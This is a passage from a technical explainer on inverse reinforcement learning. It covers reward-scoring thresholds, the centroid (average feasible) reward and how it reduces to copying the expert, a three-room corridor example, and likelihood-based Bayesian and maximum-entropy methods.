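If the observer can't explore, some transitions may remain unknown. Lazzati and colleagues then calculate the best and worst scores a reward could have, given the recordings. In the earlier case where "left" might be a shortcut from room 1 to room 3, the reward (0, 0, 1) scores 0 at best and 0.9 at worst for an expert who starts in room 1. This reward therefore meets a threshold of 1, although the inner set excludes it.

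### Why a good score is not enough

The zero reward gets the best possible score, 0, so grading doesn't remove the original difficulty. Any other reward also passes if it is scaled down enough, as with the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Lazzati and colleagues consider dividing the expert's total reward by the best achievable total, instead of subtracting one from the other. This removes the effect of scale for nonnegative rewards. In the corridor with reward (1, 0, 0), an expert who starts in room 1 and always goes right collects 1, while staying in room 1 collects 10, so the ratio is 0.1. But adding 99 to the reward in every room raises the ratio to 0.991, even though adding a constant doesn't change the agent's preferences. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that neither the ratio nor the difference is perfect, and keep the difference because it is the usual measure in reinforcement learning and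 simpler to analyse.

A good score also doesn't mean that an apprentice can safely plan with the reward. Under the recovered reward, another policy may do as well as the expert's, or nearly as well, so a planner may choose it even if it does badly under the true reward. According to Lazzati and colleagues, planning with the recovered reward is safe if every policy that is nearly optimal under it visits much the same states and takes much the same actions as the expert.

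That condition is close to requiring a margin. Choosing a reward therefore still takes a rule that separates the expert from its rivals, such as Ng and Russell's or that of Kim and colleagues, who maximise the demonstrators' lead over a poor baseline policy.

### Averaging the candidates

Lazzati and Metelli instead consider an apprentice that has to act in a new environment, perhaps with some states off limits, and knows only that the expert's reward is somewhere in the feasible set. Picking any reward from the set works if it happens to be the right one. Planning for the worst reward in the set can make the apprentice too cautious, and is computationally hard in general. They propose minimising the apprentice's average loss over the set.

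For each reward, the apprentice's loss is the best achievable total reward minus the total its own policy earns. The best achievable total doesn't depend on the apprentice's policy, so minimizing the average loss means maximizing the apprentice's average total. For a fixed policy, the total is linear in the reward, so its average over many rewards equals the total under the average reward. The apprentice should therefore plan with the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid.

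An unbounded set has no average, so they need a bounded region. The usual choice is to keep every reward between −1 and 1, but then some policies are optimal for a larger share of the region than others. Lazzati and Metelli regard this as a hidden opinion about what experts do. They bound the values and losses of the explicit form instead:

$$|V(s)| \le C_1 k_\pi, \qquad 0 \le A(s,a) \le C_2, \qquad k_\pi = \left|\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)\right|^{-1/S}$$

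Here $P_\pi$ is the transition matrix of the policy $\pi$ that the reward makes optimal, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are any positive constants. The explicit form turns values and losses into rewards, which multiplies volumes by $|\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)|$. The factor $k_\pi$ cancels this determinant, so every policy that picks one action per state gets the same volume.

The average now takes one line. The values are spread evenly around zero, so they average to zero. The losses are spread evenly between 0 and $C_2$, so they average to $C_2/2$. The average reward is therefore 0 for the expert's action and $-C_2/2$ for every other action. After a change of unit and zero point, it is

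$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there} \\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and takes another action} \\ 1/A & \text{if the expert never visits } s \end{cases}$$

where $A$ in the last line is the number of actions. In an unvisited state, each action is the expert's choice in one out of $A$ of the policies that fit the recordings.

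In the states the expert visits, this is the reward for doing whatever the expert does, because averaging cancels each shaping term against its opposite and leaves only the policy. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the expert visits every state, this reward has the same optimal policy in every new environment, so the apprentice just copies the expert. By this standard, an observer with no opinion about which rewards are likely can do no better than copy, which is rather discouraging for anyone who wants to learn the expert's aim.

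When the recordings miss some states, the centroid reward makes the apprentice do more than copy the expert. If the corridor expert starts in room 3 and stays there, an apprentice in room 1 gets 0.5 per step in rooms 1 and 2, and 1 per step for pressing "right" in room 3, so it walks to room 3. With the controls rewired, however, "right" in room 3 takes it to room 2. It then goes back and forth between the two rooms to keep earning the reward for pressing "right" in room 3.

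Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show similar behaviour. They used a 10-by-10 grid with four directions and a "stay" action. The new environment reversed all four directions and, in some runs, closed off certain squares. In one test the expert walked right for a few squares and stopped. The apprentice behaved much like a policy chosen to match the expert's visits to state-action pairs as closely as the new environment allowed. Both tried to replay the expert's actions, and they differed mainly because the centroid treats all visited states equally, while the matching policy favours those where the expert spent most of its time. The simulations compare only behaviour, so they don't measure how much the apprentice would lose under the expert's true reward.

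Also, the bounded region is neutral only in the environment where the observer watched the expert. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where it favours one policy over another once the transitions change. They treat the even spread of rewards over the region as a mathematical tool and don't claim that experts' rewards are distributed that way.

### The middle of the set and its corners

With state-only rewards, the average is more informative, because the values determine the losses and no longer cancel out. The corridor is small enough to calculate the average by hand. The closed formula doesn't cover this case, so the calculation below uses the ordinary region where each room's reward lies between −1 and 1. The program's solutions are for a small L1 penalty.

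| Expert | Ng and Russell's program | Average feasible reward | Average with $R_2 = 0$ and $R_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | (−1, −1, 1) | (−0.29, −0.24, 0.50) | (−0.07, 0, 1) |
| Stays at either end, goes right from room 2 | (0.8, −1, 1) | (0.45, −0.50, 0.50) | (0.95, 0, 1) |

A linear program gives a reward at a corner of the region. For the expert who stays at either end, that corner lies on a face of the cone, so leaving room 1 is as good as staying. The average of the feasible rewards lies inside the region, and its margins in the three rooms are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the feasible part of the region has any volume, its average makes the expert strictly optimal. The average is also unique, so two correct solvers will return the same reward, whereas they can return different ones when several rewards share the highest total margin.

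The average still depends on the shape of the region. For the expert who always goes right, the average reward is slightly higher in room 2 than in room 1, because the inequalities limit $R_1$ a little more tightly than $R_2$. The region also has the bias that Lazzati and Metelli object to, since going right everywhere is optimal for about 32 per cent of it and staying at either end is optimal for less than 2 per cent.

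### Constraints and likelihoods

Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods give up exact optimality and assume that the expert takes better actions more often. In the Bayesian model that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Q^*$ is the action value under optimal play and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. Maximum-entropy methods assume the entropy-regularised expert described earlier. A reward of zero now predicts that all actions are equally likely, which recordings can contradict. Suppose the corridor expert starts in room 1 and goes right 20 times in a row. The zero reward gives this run a probability of about one in a million. With $\beta = 1$, the reward (0, 0, 1) makes the run about 1,300 times more likely. Constant rewards and shaped versions of zero also predict random behaviour, so the same comparison counts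 against them. But it can't distinguish (0, 0, 1) from its own shaped versions, because shaping leaves the differences between action values unchanged.

Using a likelihood requires the observer to assume a particular kind of noise. The inequalities require only that no alternative be better than the expert's action, while a likelihood also treats the frequency of each action as evidence of how much better it is. If the expert never makes a mistake, doubling the reward always raises the likelihood, so the method still needs a prior or a bound to fix the scale. The observer can also mistake a frequent error for a preference, as happened in the tests with imperfect demonstrators. Kim and colleagues prove that this can matter even with good data, by constructing a set of recordings from imperfect demonstrators. With these recordings, an optimal expert loses almost nothing under any reward that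 meets their constraints, but loses at least a fixed amount under the maximum-entropy estimate.
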